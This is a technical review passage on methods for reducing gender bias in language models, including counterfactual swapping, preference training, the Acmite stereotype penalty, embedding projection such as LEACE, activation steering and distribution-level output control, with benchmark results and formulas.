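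Swapping gendered words can make sentences about pregnancy unrealistic. "She was pregnant when she became a surgeon" becomes "He was pregnant when he became a surgeon", which is grammatical but true of very few people. The survey *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (2024) repeats an older example in which a man has hot flashes because of menopause. The program can't detect the problem from its word list, which omits "pregnant" because the word has no gendered counterpart. A developer could exempt such sentences, but this one would then not provide an example of a male surgeon. Rewriting the sentence so that the man's partner is pregnant would keep it realistic but change who is pregnant.

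### Results of swapping

Lu and colleagues tested the method on a small language model of a type that predates today's chatbots. They compared the log-probability of each occupation after phrases such as "He is a" and "She is a", so they fixed the gender and measured the topic. The average gap was 0.054, so an occupation was typically about 5% more probable after one gender than the other. Simple swapping reduced the gap to 0.008 and barely affected how well the model predicted ordinary text. The version that exempted named people reduced it only to 0.029, which fits the objection about Tom. But the test phrases used words from the swap list, so a large improvement was almost guaranteed.

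Hall Maudslay and colleagues looked for associations that did not involve listed words. They trained word embeddings on swapped Wikipedia text, then used a classifier to predict whether a word had leaned male or female before the swap. It was still right 88.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Words that had leaned the same way still had similar embeddings, even though the method had weakened their direct links to "he" and "she". Some of this similarity is legitimate, since engineers and cars would be related even without gender stereotypes.

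Both studies are now mainly of historical interest, but the method is still in use. Applying it before pretraining takes a lot of computation, so *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) used a small model that trains in about 30 hours of processor time instead of more than 500. Its training text contained twice as many male words as female ones. Adding swapped sentences made the text 59% longer and clearly reduced the model's combined score on CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. Adding the same number of randomly chosen duplicates changed that score only slightly, so the balance mattered more than the repetition. Both additions made the model learn grammar more slowly.

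Results are less consistent for models that have already been pretrained, which is where most developers start. In *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B on StereoSet's anti-stereotyped sentences, their version of counterfactual augmentation. The model's gender score on StereoSet fell from 75.3 to 69.1, still far above the ideal of 50. On CrowS-Pairs, the gender score fell from 60.3 to 40.1, so the bias reversed. In GPT-2 Large, the StereoSet score for professions fell by 11 points while the score for gender rose slightly, so weakening one set of associations evidently doesn't guarantee that related ones will weaken.

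### Adding context to swapped sentences

Training on swapped text can also make a model worse at language. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (Parihar, Parde and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to sentences that no longer resemble the model's original training text. Its method, Context-CDA, first swaps the gender words in a collection of news commentary. Llama 3 8B then rewrites each swapped sentence with more context, and a filter removes the 30% that are most ambiguous to the target model. The target model trains on the rest.

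The filter uses semantic entropy. It takes several rephrasings of a sentence x, puts those with the same meaning into groups C₁, C₂ and so on, and calculates

SE(x) ≈ −(1/|C|) Σⱼ log p(Cⱼ | x),

where |C| is the number of groups. The value is high when the probability is spread over many meanings.

| Measure (ideal) | BERT, original | Plain swapping | Context-CDA | GPT-2, original | Plain swapping | Context-CDA |
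|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet stereotype score (50) | 59.95 | 58.55 | 57.75 | 63.17 | 57.34 | 56.13 |
| StereoSet language score (100) | 79.87 | 68.41 | 78.67 | 77.46 | 69.61 | 75.25 |
| CrowS-Pairs (50) | 58.01 | 54.96 | 53.43 | 51.52 | 50.01 | 50.76 |

Context-CDA's main advantage is in the language score, which fell by 11 points for BERT with plain swapping and by one point with Context-CDA. The stereotype scores improved by only about a point more than with plain swapping, and GPT-2 did slightly worse on CrowS-Pairs.

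Parihar and colleagues also examined the 20 gendered words GPT-2 rated most probable for the blank in each StereoSet sentence. Before training, the most common split was 7 male and 13 female words. Training with either method changed it only slightly, to 8 and 12. The largest model they tested had about a billion parameters, so the results may not apply to current chatbots.

When Llama 3 rewrites sentences to add context, it may also add gendered details. The filter can miss these because it removes ambiguous sentences, and a sentence can express a stereotype clearly. Trhlik and colleagues may have seen this kind of problem when they had a larger Llama model rewrite the toxic sentences in their training text. Bias fell surprisingly little, perhaps because the rewrites introduced the larger model's biases. Deleting the toxic sentences worked better.

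### Training on preferred and rejected replies

Preference training uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, one marked as better. In direct preference optimisation, or DPO, the model learns by minimising

L = −log σ( β [ log(π(y_w | x) / π₀(y_w | x)) − log(π(y_l | x) / π₀(y_l | x)) ] ).

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the preferred reply and y_l is the rejected one. The model being trained is π, and π₀ is a frozen copy of the original. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how close π stays to π₀. The loss falls when the preferred reply becomes more probable, or the rejected one less probable, than under π₀.

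For *BiasDPO*, Allam (2024) wrote more than 1,100 prompts about gender, race and religion with help from GPT-4, each paired with a preferred and a rejected reply. One prompt asks for the missing pronoun in a sentence about a nurse. The preferred reply is that the pronoun can't be determined, and the rejected reply is "she", on the grounds that nurses are usually women. Training Microsoft's small Phi-2 model on this data raised its accuracy on BBQ's gender questions from 60% to 68%.

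Allam also measured toxicity in open-ended text. It fell slightly for prompts about gender but rose for prompts about race and religion (from 0.047 to 0.061 for religion). A toxicity score is weak evidence about topics, since a story in which every nurse is a woman may contain no toxic language.

*GenderAlign* (2024) introduces a larger collection of 8,000 short dialogues covering stereotypes, discriminatory language, sexism at work and in education, and bias against marginalised genders. It reports that training on these dialogues reduces gender bias more than training on HH-RLHF, a general collection of preference data.

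DPO has no natural stopping point at parity, because its loss keeps falling as the gap between the two replies widens. If the preferred replies go against a stereotype, enough training can therefore produce the opposite stereotype. When Liu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B this way, its StereoSet score kept falling during training, and they concluded that only careful tuning could stop it near 50. Their own method swaps the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped training sets whenever the score for a type of bias drops below 50, which brought the model's gender scores to 54.7 on StereoSet and 49.6 on CrowS-Pairs. Replies like Allam's "cannot be determined" mostly avoid the problem, but they don't show a model what to do when it has to choose a character's gender.

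### Reinforcement learning at OpenAI

The strongest evidence from deployed chatbots comes from Eloundou and colleagues, who compared four OpenAI models before and after reinforcement learning. The earlier versions had already been trained on example answers. The comparison covered 18 tasks, including story writing and career advice, and a random sample of chats.

Harmful gender stereotypes were less common after reinforcement learning in every case. Based on a line fitted to all the results, the rate after reinforcement learning was about a fifth of the rate before it, and the reductions ranged from roughly threefold to twelvefold. OpenAI may have made other changes at the same stage, so reinforcement learning may not account for the whole reduction.

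The training could also affect topics. When asked "What is 44:4", the earlier version of GPT-4o mini gave Melissa an answer about adults and infants, and gave Anthony one about chromosomes and genetic algorithms. The final version told both that 44 divided by 4 is 11. This is only one example, but it suggests that some of the improvement may come from better answers in general. Greater accuracy would help less with stories, which have no correct answer.

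### A penalty on the influence of stereotypes

Preference pairs teach a model about particular sentences, but the same stereotype can appear in many others. In *Acmite*, Lan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) try to train against the stereotype itself. They had the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash extract 3,953 stereotypes from two existing collections and store each as a group, a description and a subject area. DeepSeek also wrote a "fair reference" for each. For the stereotype that women lack technical competence, the fair reference is that women can have technical expertise and solve complex problems.

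During training, the program finds up to three stored stereotypes that are relevant to a prompt. It then calculates the model's next-word probabilities in three versions: p₀ for the prompt alone, p_s with a stereotype added, and p_f with its fair reference added instead. The loss is

L = L_anchor + λ₁ KL(p_s ‖ p₀) + λ₂ KL(p_s ‖ p_f),

where KL measures how far one distribution is from another, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each penalty. The first KL term approximates the mutual information between the reply and the stereotype, because

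I(reply; stereotype | prompt) = E[ KL( p(reply | prompt, stereotype) ‖ p(reply | prompt) ) ].

Suppose a prompt asks for a woman's job, and the model answers "nurse" or "engineer" equally often. Adding a stereotype about caring women raises "nurse" to 80%. The divergence is

0.8 log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.28 bits,

and training pushes it towards zero.

If the model already answers "nurse" 80% of the time without the stereotype, adding the stereotype may change nothing, so this penalty can be zero even though the model is biased. The fair reference is meant to cover that case. If the fair reference lowers "nurse" to 60%, the other penalty is 0.13 bits. That penalty is zero when the two versions match and grows again if "nurse" drops below 60%, so the model gains nothing from reversing the stereotype.

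Both penalties apply to prompts with a stereotype added. The anchor term trains the reply to the plain prompt, using the model's earlier replies with any unprompted gender assumptions removed by DeepSeek. The mutual information in this method is therefore different from the dependence between gender and topic. A model could learn to ignore inserted stereotypes and still write about different subjects for daughters and sons.

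In a test on Phi-4-mini, removing the mutual-information penalty cut the average improvement across eight benchmark measures from 22.9% to 2.4%. Removing the fair reference cut it to 18.3%.

The training changes only an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the software switches on only when a request is similar enough to a stored stereotype. Phi-4-mini's accuracy on everyday physical reasoning was originally 77.2%. It fell to 69.2% with the adapter always on, but only to 76.9% with selective use. Selective use therefore limits the damage to unrelated tasks, but the method does nothing for a request that falls below the similarity threshold. "Write a bedtime story for my daughter" might be such a request, since it contains no stereotype.

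### The methods compared on three models

Lan and colleagues compared Acmite with five other methods on three models. Two of the five methods used the BiasDPO and GenderAlign data, and a third, SynDebias, trains on synthetic examples. BiasEdit edits a model's weights directly, and DSO steers its internal states. The BBQ bias score, which ranges from −100 to 100, covers questions that the accompanying text doesn't answer, and BBQ accuracy covers the rest. The last column gives the average score on three tests of science, mathematics and physical reasoning.

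| Model | Method | BBQ bias (ideal 0) | BBQ accuracy | CrowS-Pairs (ideal 50) | StereoSet (ideal 50) | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | Original | −1.59 | 89.42 | 59.06 | 67.45 | 73.10 |
| | BiasDPO | −1.09 | 86.85 | 59.38 | 65.97 | 73.37 |
| | SynDebias | −2.54 | 89.25 | 59.38 | 68.32 | 72.95 |
| | GenderAlign | −0.49 | 62.13 | 60.62 | 67.02 | 70.26 |
| | BiasEdit | −0.92 | 74.40 | 53.25 | 71.20 | 57.77 |
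| | DSO | −1.52 | 89.85 | 60.00 | 66.49 | 73.08 |
| | Acmite | −0.46 | 90.09 | 55.63 | 64.39 | 73.24 |
| Qwen3 4B | Original | 0.14 | 86.57 | 57.50 | 67.54 | 68.21 |
| | BiasDPO | 0.71 | 83.53 | 58.13 | 67.54 | 66.36 |
| | SynDebias | −0.14 | 86.53 | 58.75 | 68.06 | 68.28 |
| | GenderAlign | 1.87 | 85.05 | 57.81 | 67.02 | 65.52 |
| | BiasEdit | 0.21 | 86.07 | 56.87 | 61.78 | 57.80 |
| | DSO | 0.42 | 86.74 | 57.81 | 67.54 | 68.05 |
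| | Acmite | 0.00 | 86.78 | 56.25 | 67.02 | 68.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 1.55 | 81.21 | 63.44 | 70.68 | 75.54 |
| | BiasDPO | 0.99 | 81.03 | 62.81 | 70.16 | 67.51 |
| | SynDebias | 0.81 | 81.77 | 64.69 | 74.35 | 75.58 |
| | GenderAlign | −1.80 | 39.32 | 61.56 | 71.73 | 67.94 |
| | BiasEdit | 1.13 | 82.26 | 61.25 | 68.59 | 67.19 |
| | DSO | 1.98 | 81.14 | 63.44 | 70.68 | 75.59 |
| | Acmite | 0.71 | 82.55 | 59.38 | 68.06 | 74.29 |

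Acmite is the only method that moved all three bias scores in the table closer to the ideal for every model, but some of the gains are tiny. The steps between the percentages imply that this part of CrowS-Pairs has about 320 sentence pairs and StereoSet has 191 items, so Qwen3 improved by only four pairs on CrowS-Pairs and one item on StereoSet. Even Acmite's best StereoSet score, 64.39, is much closer to the original model's score than to the ideal of 50.

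Qwen3's results also show why a good score on one benchmark can be misleading. Before any debiasing, its BBQ bias was 0.14, almost perfect, but it preferred the stereotyped option in 57.5% of CrowS-Pairs items and 67.5% of StereoSet items. A model can learn to answer "unknown" on BBQ and still assign higher probability to the stereotyped sentences in the other two benchmarks.

Several methods made some scores worse. SynDebias raised the CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet scores of all three models. BiasEdit brought Phi-4-mini closest to 50 on CrowS-Pairs, but worsened its StereoSet score and lowered its score on the general tests by 15 points. Training on GenderAlign cut Llama's BBQ accuracy from 81% to 39%, not far above the 33% expected from random answers. Lan and colleagues ran all the competing methods themselves, so unsuitable settings may partly explain such a large drop.

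After BiasDPO training, all three models became more accurate on BBQ questions that the text doesn't answer and less accurate on those it does. A simpler explanation for these results is that the models apparently learned to reply "unknown" more often, as the pair about the nurse teaches them to, even when the text gave the answer.

### Long text and unlisted subtopics

None of these studies reports how the topic distribution of full-length stories for women and men changed after debiasing. The OpenAI comparison comes closest because it included stories, but it counted harmful stereotypes rather than topics. None of the studies trains a model on some subtopics and tests it on others, either. That experiment would be fairly simple. A researcher could remove every training example about medicine, debias the model on the rest, and check whether the gender gap between its fictional paediatricians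 and surgeons had narrowed.

The methods would probably differ in effectiveness, because swapping affects every subtopic in the training text, while preference pairs and stored stereotypes directly address only the subjects someone included. Lan and colleagues hope that shared concepts will carry over to new wording. Gains on three differently built benchmarks give this some support, but all three consist of short items about familiar stereotypes.

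The only free writing in their paper is four selected examples, each two or three sentences long. In one, the original model made a chief executive a man and the assistant a woman, and the debiased model left both genders out. In another, a couple have promotions in different cities, and moving would affect childcare. The original model had the husband move and the wife stay, and mentioned hiring a nanny. The debiased model didn't specify who moved, but dropped childcare from the story. One example can't show that the training caused the omission, but a test that checks only for gendered roles would count this output as a success.

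## Debiasing experiments: removing gender from internal representations

A developer can also edit a model's internal calculations without changing its training. Language models turn text into lists of numbers, and if gender occupies an identifiable part of those numbers, a program can delete that part. Some methods mathematically guarantee that gender has been removed, in a narrow sense. The guarantees don't cover the effect on topics, because the numbers that encode gender overlap with those that encode what a text is about.

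### Words and contexts as vectors

A list of numbers such as a word's embedding is a vector, which you can picture as an arrow pointing to a location. A language model starts with the embeddings of the words in a text and passes them through a series of layers, which combine each word's vector with those of the words before it. In "My daughter wants a story about", the vector for "about" can therefore contain information about the daughter. The model calculates the probability of each possible next word from the last word's vector. Researchers call the vectors inside the layers hidden states or activations.

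A direction among these vectors can correspond to a meaning. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied embeddings made from Google News articles. Subtracting the vector for "woman" from the vector for "man" gave roughly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king", or "homemaker" from "computer programmer". They generated 150 word pairs that differed in the same way as "she" and "he", and had ten Americans rate each pair. At least half of the raters saw a gender stereotype in 29 pairs, including nurse and surgeon. The raters considered ovarian cancer and prostate cancer an appropriate pair.

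To find a gender direction, Bolukbasi and colleagues took ten pairs such as she/he and mother/father, subtracted one word of each pair from the other, and calculated the single direction that best accounted for the ten differences. Call it g, and scale it to length 1. For any word vector v, the product v·g measures how far v points along the gender direction. Subtracting that part gives

v′ = v − (v·g)g.

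Suppose that vectors have only two coordinates and that g = (1, 0), so the first coordinate is gender, with positive values for female. Let the second run from machines (negative) to care (positive). For "nurse", v·g is 0.6, and the projection is (0.6, 0.8) − 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.8). With three more invented words:

| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0.8) |
| Nanny | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 0.6) |
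| Mechanic | (−0.6, −0.8) | (0, −0.8) |
| Engineer | (−0.8, −0.6) | (0, −0.6) |

Bolukbasi and colleagues exempted words that are gendered by definition, such as "mother". They also adjusted pairs like grandmother/grandfather so that every neutral word was equally close to both. This removes a real difference in usage, since people say "to grandfather a regulation" but not "to grandmother a regulation". But after the adjustment, a simple program that chose story subjects by their closeness to "daughter" or "son" would choose the same ones for both.

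### Why former gender is still visible

After projection, the gender coordinate is zero for all four words in the table, but the second coordinate still separates the two that used to be female from the two that used to be male. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, found the same thing in real embeddings. They took the 500 most female and 500 most male words, leaving out words like "mother", and had an algorithm sort them into two clusters by similarity alone. The clusters matched the words' original gender 99.9% of the time before projection and 92.5% after it.

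A classifier was also trained on 1,000 projected words and tested on 4,000 others. It identified which gender a word had originally leaned toward 88.9% of the time, compared with 98.3% without projection. A second method trains embeddings to keep gender in one coordinate, which can then be removed. The classifier was more accurate on these embeddings, at 96.5%. "Nurse" was no longer closer to female words such as "she" than to male words, but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", which had also leaned female.

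Some of this closeness is legitimate, as with the embeddings trained on gender-swapped text. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of "chemist", which is naturally near other scientific words. The clustering test can't distinguish such cases from leftover stereotypes.

The clusters that survive debiasing are largely topics. To erase the last trace of the words' former gender associations, a developer would have to make care words resemble machine words, and the model needs that difference to write sensibly about either. The harm from this trace probably depends on the gender cue. Projection can remove the direct link between an explicit cue such as "daughter" and neutral words, but it does less when the cue is itself a subject, such as a hobby.

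Bolukbasi and colleagues had already noticed this indirect route. They measured how much of the similarity between two words w and v came from gender with

β = [w·v − (w′·v′) / (‖w′‖ ‖v′‖)] / (w·v),

where w′ and v′ are the projected vectors and ‖ ‖ is length. For "receptionist" and "softball", β was 67%. After debiasing, "receptionist" was no longer among the five occupations furthest towards softball and away from football, but "bookkeeper" still was. A system built on these embeddings might therefore still link a softball player to bookkeeping, without any mention of her gender.

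### Iterative nullspace projection

Bolukbasi and colleagues chose their word pairs by hand, and gender may also show up in directions nobody thought of. Ravfogel and colleagues let a program find them. Their method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors. A linear classifier multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. The program removes the direction w₁ that the classifier used, trains a new classifier on what is left, removes its direction w₂, and continues until no new classifier does better than guessing. After n rounds, with each direction scaled to length 1, a vector x has become

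x′ = x − (x·w₁)w₁ − (x·w₂)w₂ − … − (x·wₙ)wₙ.

The learned directions worked much better than hand-picked ones. With ten directions based on word pairs removed, a linear classifier could still identify a word's gender 80.7% of the time. With ten learned directions removed, it could do so 54.4% of the time, and after 35 rounds, 49.3%. The two clusters that Gonen and Goldberg found also disappeared almost completely.

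However, the method only prevents linear classifiers from recovering gender. A small neural network, which can learn non-linear patterns, still recovered it with 85.0% accuracy after the 35 rounds. Across a list of professions, the correlation between a word's original gender lean and that of its neighbours fell only from 0.852 to 0.734. Language models are also non-linear, so they could in principle use the same information as the small network.

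### LEACE

*LEACE* (2023) replaces the repeated training with a single formula. It proves that a linear predictor can gain nothing from a set of vectors exactly when the average vector is the same for every group. The reason is fairly simple. A linear predictor's average output for women depends only on the women's average vector, so if women and men have the same average, its average output must be the same for both. Among all linear edits that equalise the averages, LEACE makes the smallest change, measured by mean squared distance. The formula is

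r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ),

where μ is the average of all the vectors. W rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the part correlated with gender, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. With two genders, this removes a single direction.

With the first two words in the table labelled female and the other two male, LEACE moves "nurse" and "engineer" to the same point, (−0.1, 0.1), and "nanny" and "mechanic" to (0.1, −0.1). This makes the averages for the two genders equal, but it also removes the difference between care and machines, because that difference always coincided with gender in this example. Real vectors have hundreds of coordinates or more, so they lose far less. They still lose some information about any subject that is more common for one gender.

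Removing fewer directions seems to limit the damage. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared 35 rounds of nullspace projection with a single projection along the difference between the average vectors of the two gender classes. The single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about equally well and changed the nearest neighbours of fewer words, but the 35 rounds did better on WEAT.

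The LEACE guarantee also covers only predictors trained in the usual way, by minimising a smooth measure of error. Suppose three women have the values −2, 1 and 1 on some coordinate, and three men have 2, −1 and −1. Both averages are zero, so LEACE would change nothing. Yet the rule "guess a woman if the value is positive" is right for four of the six people. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the related point that a linear score can still rank members of the two groups differently when their averages are equal.

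### Gender within a subtopic

Equal averages for men and women can hide opposite differences within subtopics, just as equal totals can in a model's outputs. Suppose that on one coordinate, female paediatricians have the value 1 and male ones −1, while female surgeons have −1 and male ones 1. If the four groups are the same size, the average is zero for both genders, so LEACE leaves the coordinate unchanged. But any model that can also read the specialty from the vector can work out the gender every time, and a language model may do this when it describes a surgeon.

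Ravfogel and colleagues noted that gender might be hidden across a whole set of biographies but still detectable among the nurses, so they trained each round's classifier on people from one randomly chosen profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* likewise distinguishes the global guarantee from a constraint that applies separately within each category of a task. A developer may need both. If women's and men's average vectors are equal within every profession but a larger share of the women than of the men are nurses, the overall averages will still differ.

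The version that worked profession by profession was tested on a program that used vectors from the language model BERT to predict which of 28 professions a person had from their biography. It reduced the typical gap between women and men in how often the program identified a profession correctly from 18.4 to 9.5 percentage points, but overall accuracy also fell, from 80.9% to 75.2%. The remaining gaps still tended to favour whichever gender was more common in a profession, though less strongly than before.

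### Uneven effects on women and men

Removing a gender direction can weaken one gender's associations while strengthening the other's. In *The Birth of Bias*, Van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on about 90 million words of Wikipedia and tracked how it learned to represent gender. Most of the gender information ended up in a single coordinate of the word embeddings, which alone could classify gendered words with about 90% accuracy. That coordinate mainly separated female words from all others, and the information marking male words was spread over the remaining coordinates.

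They then applied nullspace projection to the fully trained model and compared four occupations that leaned female, such as nurse, with four that leaned male, such as mechanic. One round of projection sharply reduced the female lean in the embeddings but increased the average male lean. Both fell substantially only after several more rounds.

The model's behaviour showed a different imbalance. Van der Wal and colleagues gave it sentences such as "A janitor is playing the guitar" and checked whether its internal vector for each was closer to the version about a man or the one about a woman. The first round reduced the male lean more than the female one, and they have no satisfying explanation for this. Three rounds reduced both with little damage to the model's ability to predict text. Eight occupations in one small model of an older type can't show how common such reversals are, but they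 are a good reason to report the results for women and men separately, because an average could have hidden the increase.

### What happens to the text

Most of these experiments measure vectors or classifiers. In *Intervention Lens*, Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024) instead turned the edited vectors back into text. They encoded each of about 14,500 short biographies as a single vector, edited the gender information in it, and had a second program reconstruct a biography from the result. They either erased gender with LEACE or used MiMiC, which gives one gender's vectors the average and spread of the other's. To account for reconstruction errors, they compared the results with biographies reconstructed from unedited vectors.

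As expected, pronouns and names changed, but so did words about people's work and interests:

| Edit | More common afterwards | Less common afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Gender erased from women's biographies | authority, adventure, showcase | classrooms, compassion, babies |
| Gender erased from men's biographies | colleagues, advocates, teach | elite, theater, mentor |
| Men's biographies changed to women's | domestic, maternal | enterprise, hardware, prof |
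| Women's biographies changed to men's | developer, veterinary | abuse, lingerie, desire |

Edits that turned male doctors into women often also changed their title from "Dr." to "Ms." In one case, a stronger version of MiMiC changed the subtopic along with the gender, turning a male Florida lawyer with no stated specialty into a woman who practised family law and handled child custody.

Erasing gender didn't produce neutral text either. Before the edit, human raters thought 85% of the women's biographies were about women and 11% were about men. After LEACE, the figures were 26% and 66%, and the raters found the gender unclear in only 8%. The reconstruction program apparently defaulted to describing men when the vector no longer indicated a gender.

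The shifts in theme probably result directly from how the methods work. Women and men in the collection have different mixes of professions, so the difference between their average vectors includes teaching and software as well as "she" and "he". Equalising the averages therefore changes the professions along with the pronouns. Moving themes towards the middle is roughly what a parity target requires for a bedtime story, but it introduces errors in a biography.

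The word lists are only suggestive, because ranking by log-odds ratio favours rare words and the reconstruction program sometimes altered places and numbers by itself. The program that encoded the biographies was also not a chatbot, so these results don't show that a chatbot's stories would change in the same way.

### Projection and steering in language models

In a language model, an edit to one word's embedding passes through many layers before it affects the output. Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, tested how much such an edit changes the output. For prompts such as "My CEO said that", they divided the probability of the more likely pronoun, "he" or "she", by that of the other, so a ratio of 1 means the two are equally likely. In a small standard Transformer, the average ratio was 7.02. Projecting the he–she direction out of the profession's embedding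 reduced it only to 6.72.

Hewitt and colleagues also built a model with a different design, the Backpack, which gives each word 16 vectors and predicts the next word from a weighted sum of them. One of the 16 held the gender stereotype for many professions. Deleting it lowered the ratio from 4.34 to 2.88, and reducing it by the best amount for each profession lowered the ratio to 2.16. The edit worked better because the vector contributes to the output in the same direction in every context. However, few developers would switch to a new design for this reason alone, and the test measured pronouns rather than topics.

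Existing models may not store gender in any one place. Joniak and Aizawa (2022), in *Gender Biases and Where to Find Them*, disabled parts of BERT's attention heads, the components that combine information from different words, while training the model to separate gendered words from stereotyped ones. When they removed small blocks of weights, the blocks came from many heads, and at most 8 heads disappeared entirely. When they removed only whole heads, they removed between 58 and 93 of the model's 144. Both results suggest that the associations are spread over many heads. Versions with StereoSet scores near the ideal of 50 also did much worse on general language tests. One version's StereoSet score fell from 62.8 to 49.5, but its average on the general tests fell from 79.3 to 64.9. Disabling parts of a model for any purpose usually harms it, so this doesn't prove that the model needs its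 gender associations to work well.

Steering is more flexible than deleting a direction f because the developer can choose how much of f to add. It changes an activation v into v + cf, where a negative c weakens the feature. Researchers often find these directions with a sparse autoencoder, a program that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Anthropic's *Evaluating Feature Steering* (2024) tested steering on Claude 3 Sonnet. Moderate steering could change bias scores without much loss of ability, but strong steering could make the model unusable. Steering some features that appeared to concern gender bias also changed age bias scores, so the text that activates a feature does not reliably predict the effects of steering it. Steering a feature related to neutrality lowered bias scores in nine categories.

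That model is now old, and the study measured answers to test questions. Later work has not resolved the difficulty. In the comparison by Lan and colleagues, the steering method DSO barely changed the benchmark scores. An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* that a model's internal representation of a first name shifts with the occupations mentioned nearby, so the gender in a vector already depends partly on the topic. Names with more feminine representations often made jobs held mostly by women more probable, but the representations were not a reliable way to detect bias in the model's answers.

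### Swapping activations in bedtime stories

In their study of bedtime stories, Muthukumarana and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether gender information that can be read from a model's activations controls what the model writes. They trained a classifier on activations from Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28 layers, to tell whether a prompt asked for a story for a daughter or a son. On countries it hadn't seen, the classifier was right 99.75% of the time at layer 7, 99.87% at layer 14 and 100% at layer 21. This is unsurprising, because the prompt stated the child's gender. Adding the activations to a statistical model did not clearly improve its predictions of how much the stories for daughters and sons would differ.

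Just before the model began a story for a son, they then replaced the vector at the last position of the prompt with the one from the matching prompt for a daughter, and did the reverse for daughters. If that vector controlled the difference, the stories should have moved towards those for the other gender. As a control, they changed the vector by the same amount in a random direction. The test covered 96 combinations of country and narrator, with five stories for each version.

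Without any intervention, sons' stories had 4.83 more agency words and 8.99 fewer communion words per 1,000 than daughters' stories. Swaps were compared with random changes across three layers, two kinds of words and two directions of swapping. None of the 12 comparisons was statistically significant, and the smallest p-value after correction for the number of tests was 0.744. In the comparison closest to significance, daughters' stories gained communion words when they received a vector from a son's prompt, the opposite of the expected effect.

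The margins of error limit how large an effect could have been missed. For communion, every 95% interval excludes a shift in the expected direction of more than about a fifth of the original gap. For agency, the intervals are wider and allow a shift of up to about half the gap. The vector at the last position therefore doesn't seem to carry most of the communion difference at any of the three layers, even though a classifier can read the child's gender from it almost perfectly.

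However, the swap changed the activations at only one position in the prompt. The model could still draw on the vectors for the words that stated the child's gender as it wrote each new word, which may be why the swap had so little effect. The experiment also tested only one small model from 2024 and counted words rather than topics, and the counts for agency had matched human judgements poorly. A stronger test would replace the activations at every position from the gender word onwards, in several larger models, and record the subjects of the stories.

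## Debiasing experiments: setting the distribution of outputs directly

Most debiasing methods weaken a gender association without specifying how often each gender or topic should appear. A developer can instead choose the shares and then train the model to produce them, request them in the prompt, or select outputs to match them. Some of these methods bring the share of women close to a target, but that doesn't by itself change what the model writes about women. None of the experiments set the shares of topics separately for women and men.

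### Why judging each output is not enough

Suppose a developer wants half of the lawyers in a model's stories to be women. A single story can't meet or miss this target, because a share is a property of many stories. Reinforcement learning usually rewards each output separately. If every story about a woman earns r_F, every story about a man earns r_M, and s is the share of women, the average reward is

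s × r_F + (1 − s) × r_M.

If r_F, the reward for a female lawyer, is higher than the reward for a male lawyer, the average reward keeps rising with the share of women until every lawyer is a woman. If the two rewards are equal, every share gives the same average reward, so nothing holds the model at 50%. A penalty for departing from the original model can stop the share at an intermediate value, but the developer then has to calculate the reward that produces the intended share, and that reward differs between occupations.

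In *MaD-RL*, Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues at Meta (2026) observed this kind of drift in a task unrelated to gender. They first trained a small Qwen model to solve mathematics problems in five languages, using each about equally often, then rewarded it only for correct answers. The model drifted towards Chinese on one set of problems and towards Spanish on another, although the reward favoured neither language.

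Preference training can fail in a similar way. Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, used DPO to train four models to name women and men equally often for each occupation. After training, each model always named the same gender for a given occupation. They attribute this to DPO's tendency to converge on a single best answer. That is probably not the whole explanation, because half of the training pairs favoured women and half favoured men, and DPO's loss on such pairs is lowest when the model's balance between the genders stays as it was before training.

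### Constraints on averages

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, expressed the target as a constraint on an average. Let φ(x) be 1 if text x is about a woman and 0 otherwise. The average of φ is then the share of texts about women, so the target is

E_p[φ(x)] = 0.5,

where p is the distribution of texts the developer wants. Many distributions meet this constraint, including one that just repeats the same two sentences. Khalifa and colleagues therefore chose the one closest to the original model a, as measured by

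KL(p ‖ a) = Σₓ p(x) log[p(x) / a(x)].

The solution is

p(x) ∝ a(x) exp(λφ(x)),

where ∝ means "proportional to" and the number λ sets the strength of the change. Every text about a woman becomes e^λ times as probable relative to every text about a man. The constraint gives no reason to prefer one text about a woman to another, so their probabilities relative to each other stay the same.

To find λ, the researchers sampled texts from the original model, gave each a weight of exp(λφ(x)), and adjusted λ until the weighted average of φ(x) was close to the target. With a single yes-or-no feature, e^λ is the target odds divided by the original odds. Several features can each have their own λ.

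The formula gives the relative probabilities of finished texts, but a language model has to write one word at a time. Khalifa and colleagues therefore trained a model to approximate p. A copy of the model, q, generated texts, and the training raised the probability of each text in proportion to

a(x) exp(λφ(x)) / q(x).

Whenever the model in training came closer to p than q was, it took over as the new q.

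The method was tested on a version of GPT-2 trained on Wikipedia biographies. Only 7.4% of the biographies it generated were about women, so a 50% target requires an e^λ of about 12.5. Training raised the share to about 36%. The exact solution would give 50%, so the shortfall came from the approximations. One was the search for λ, which could stop when the estimated share was still up to ten percentage points from the target.

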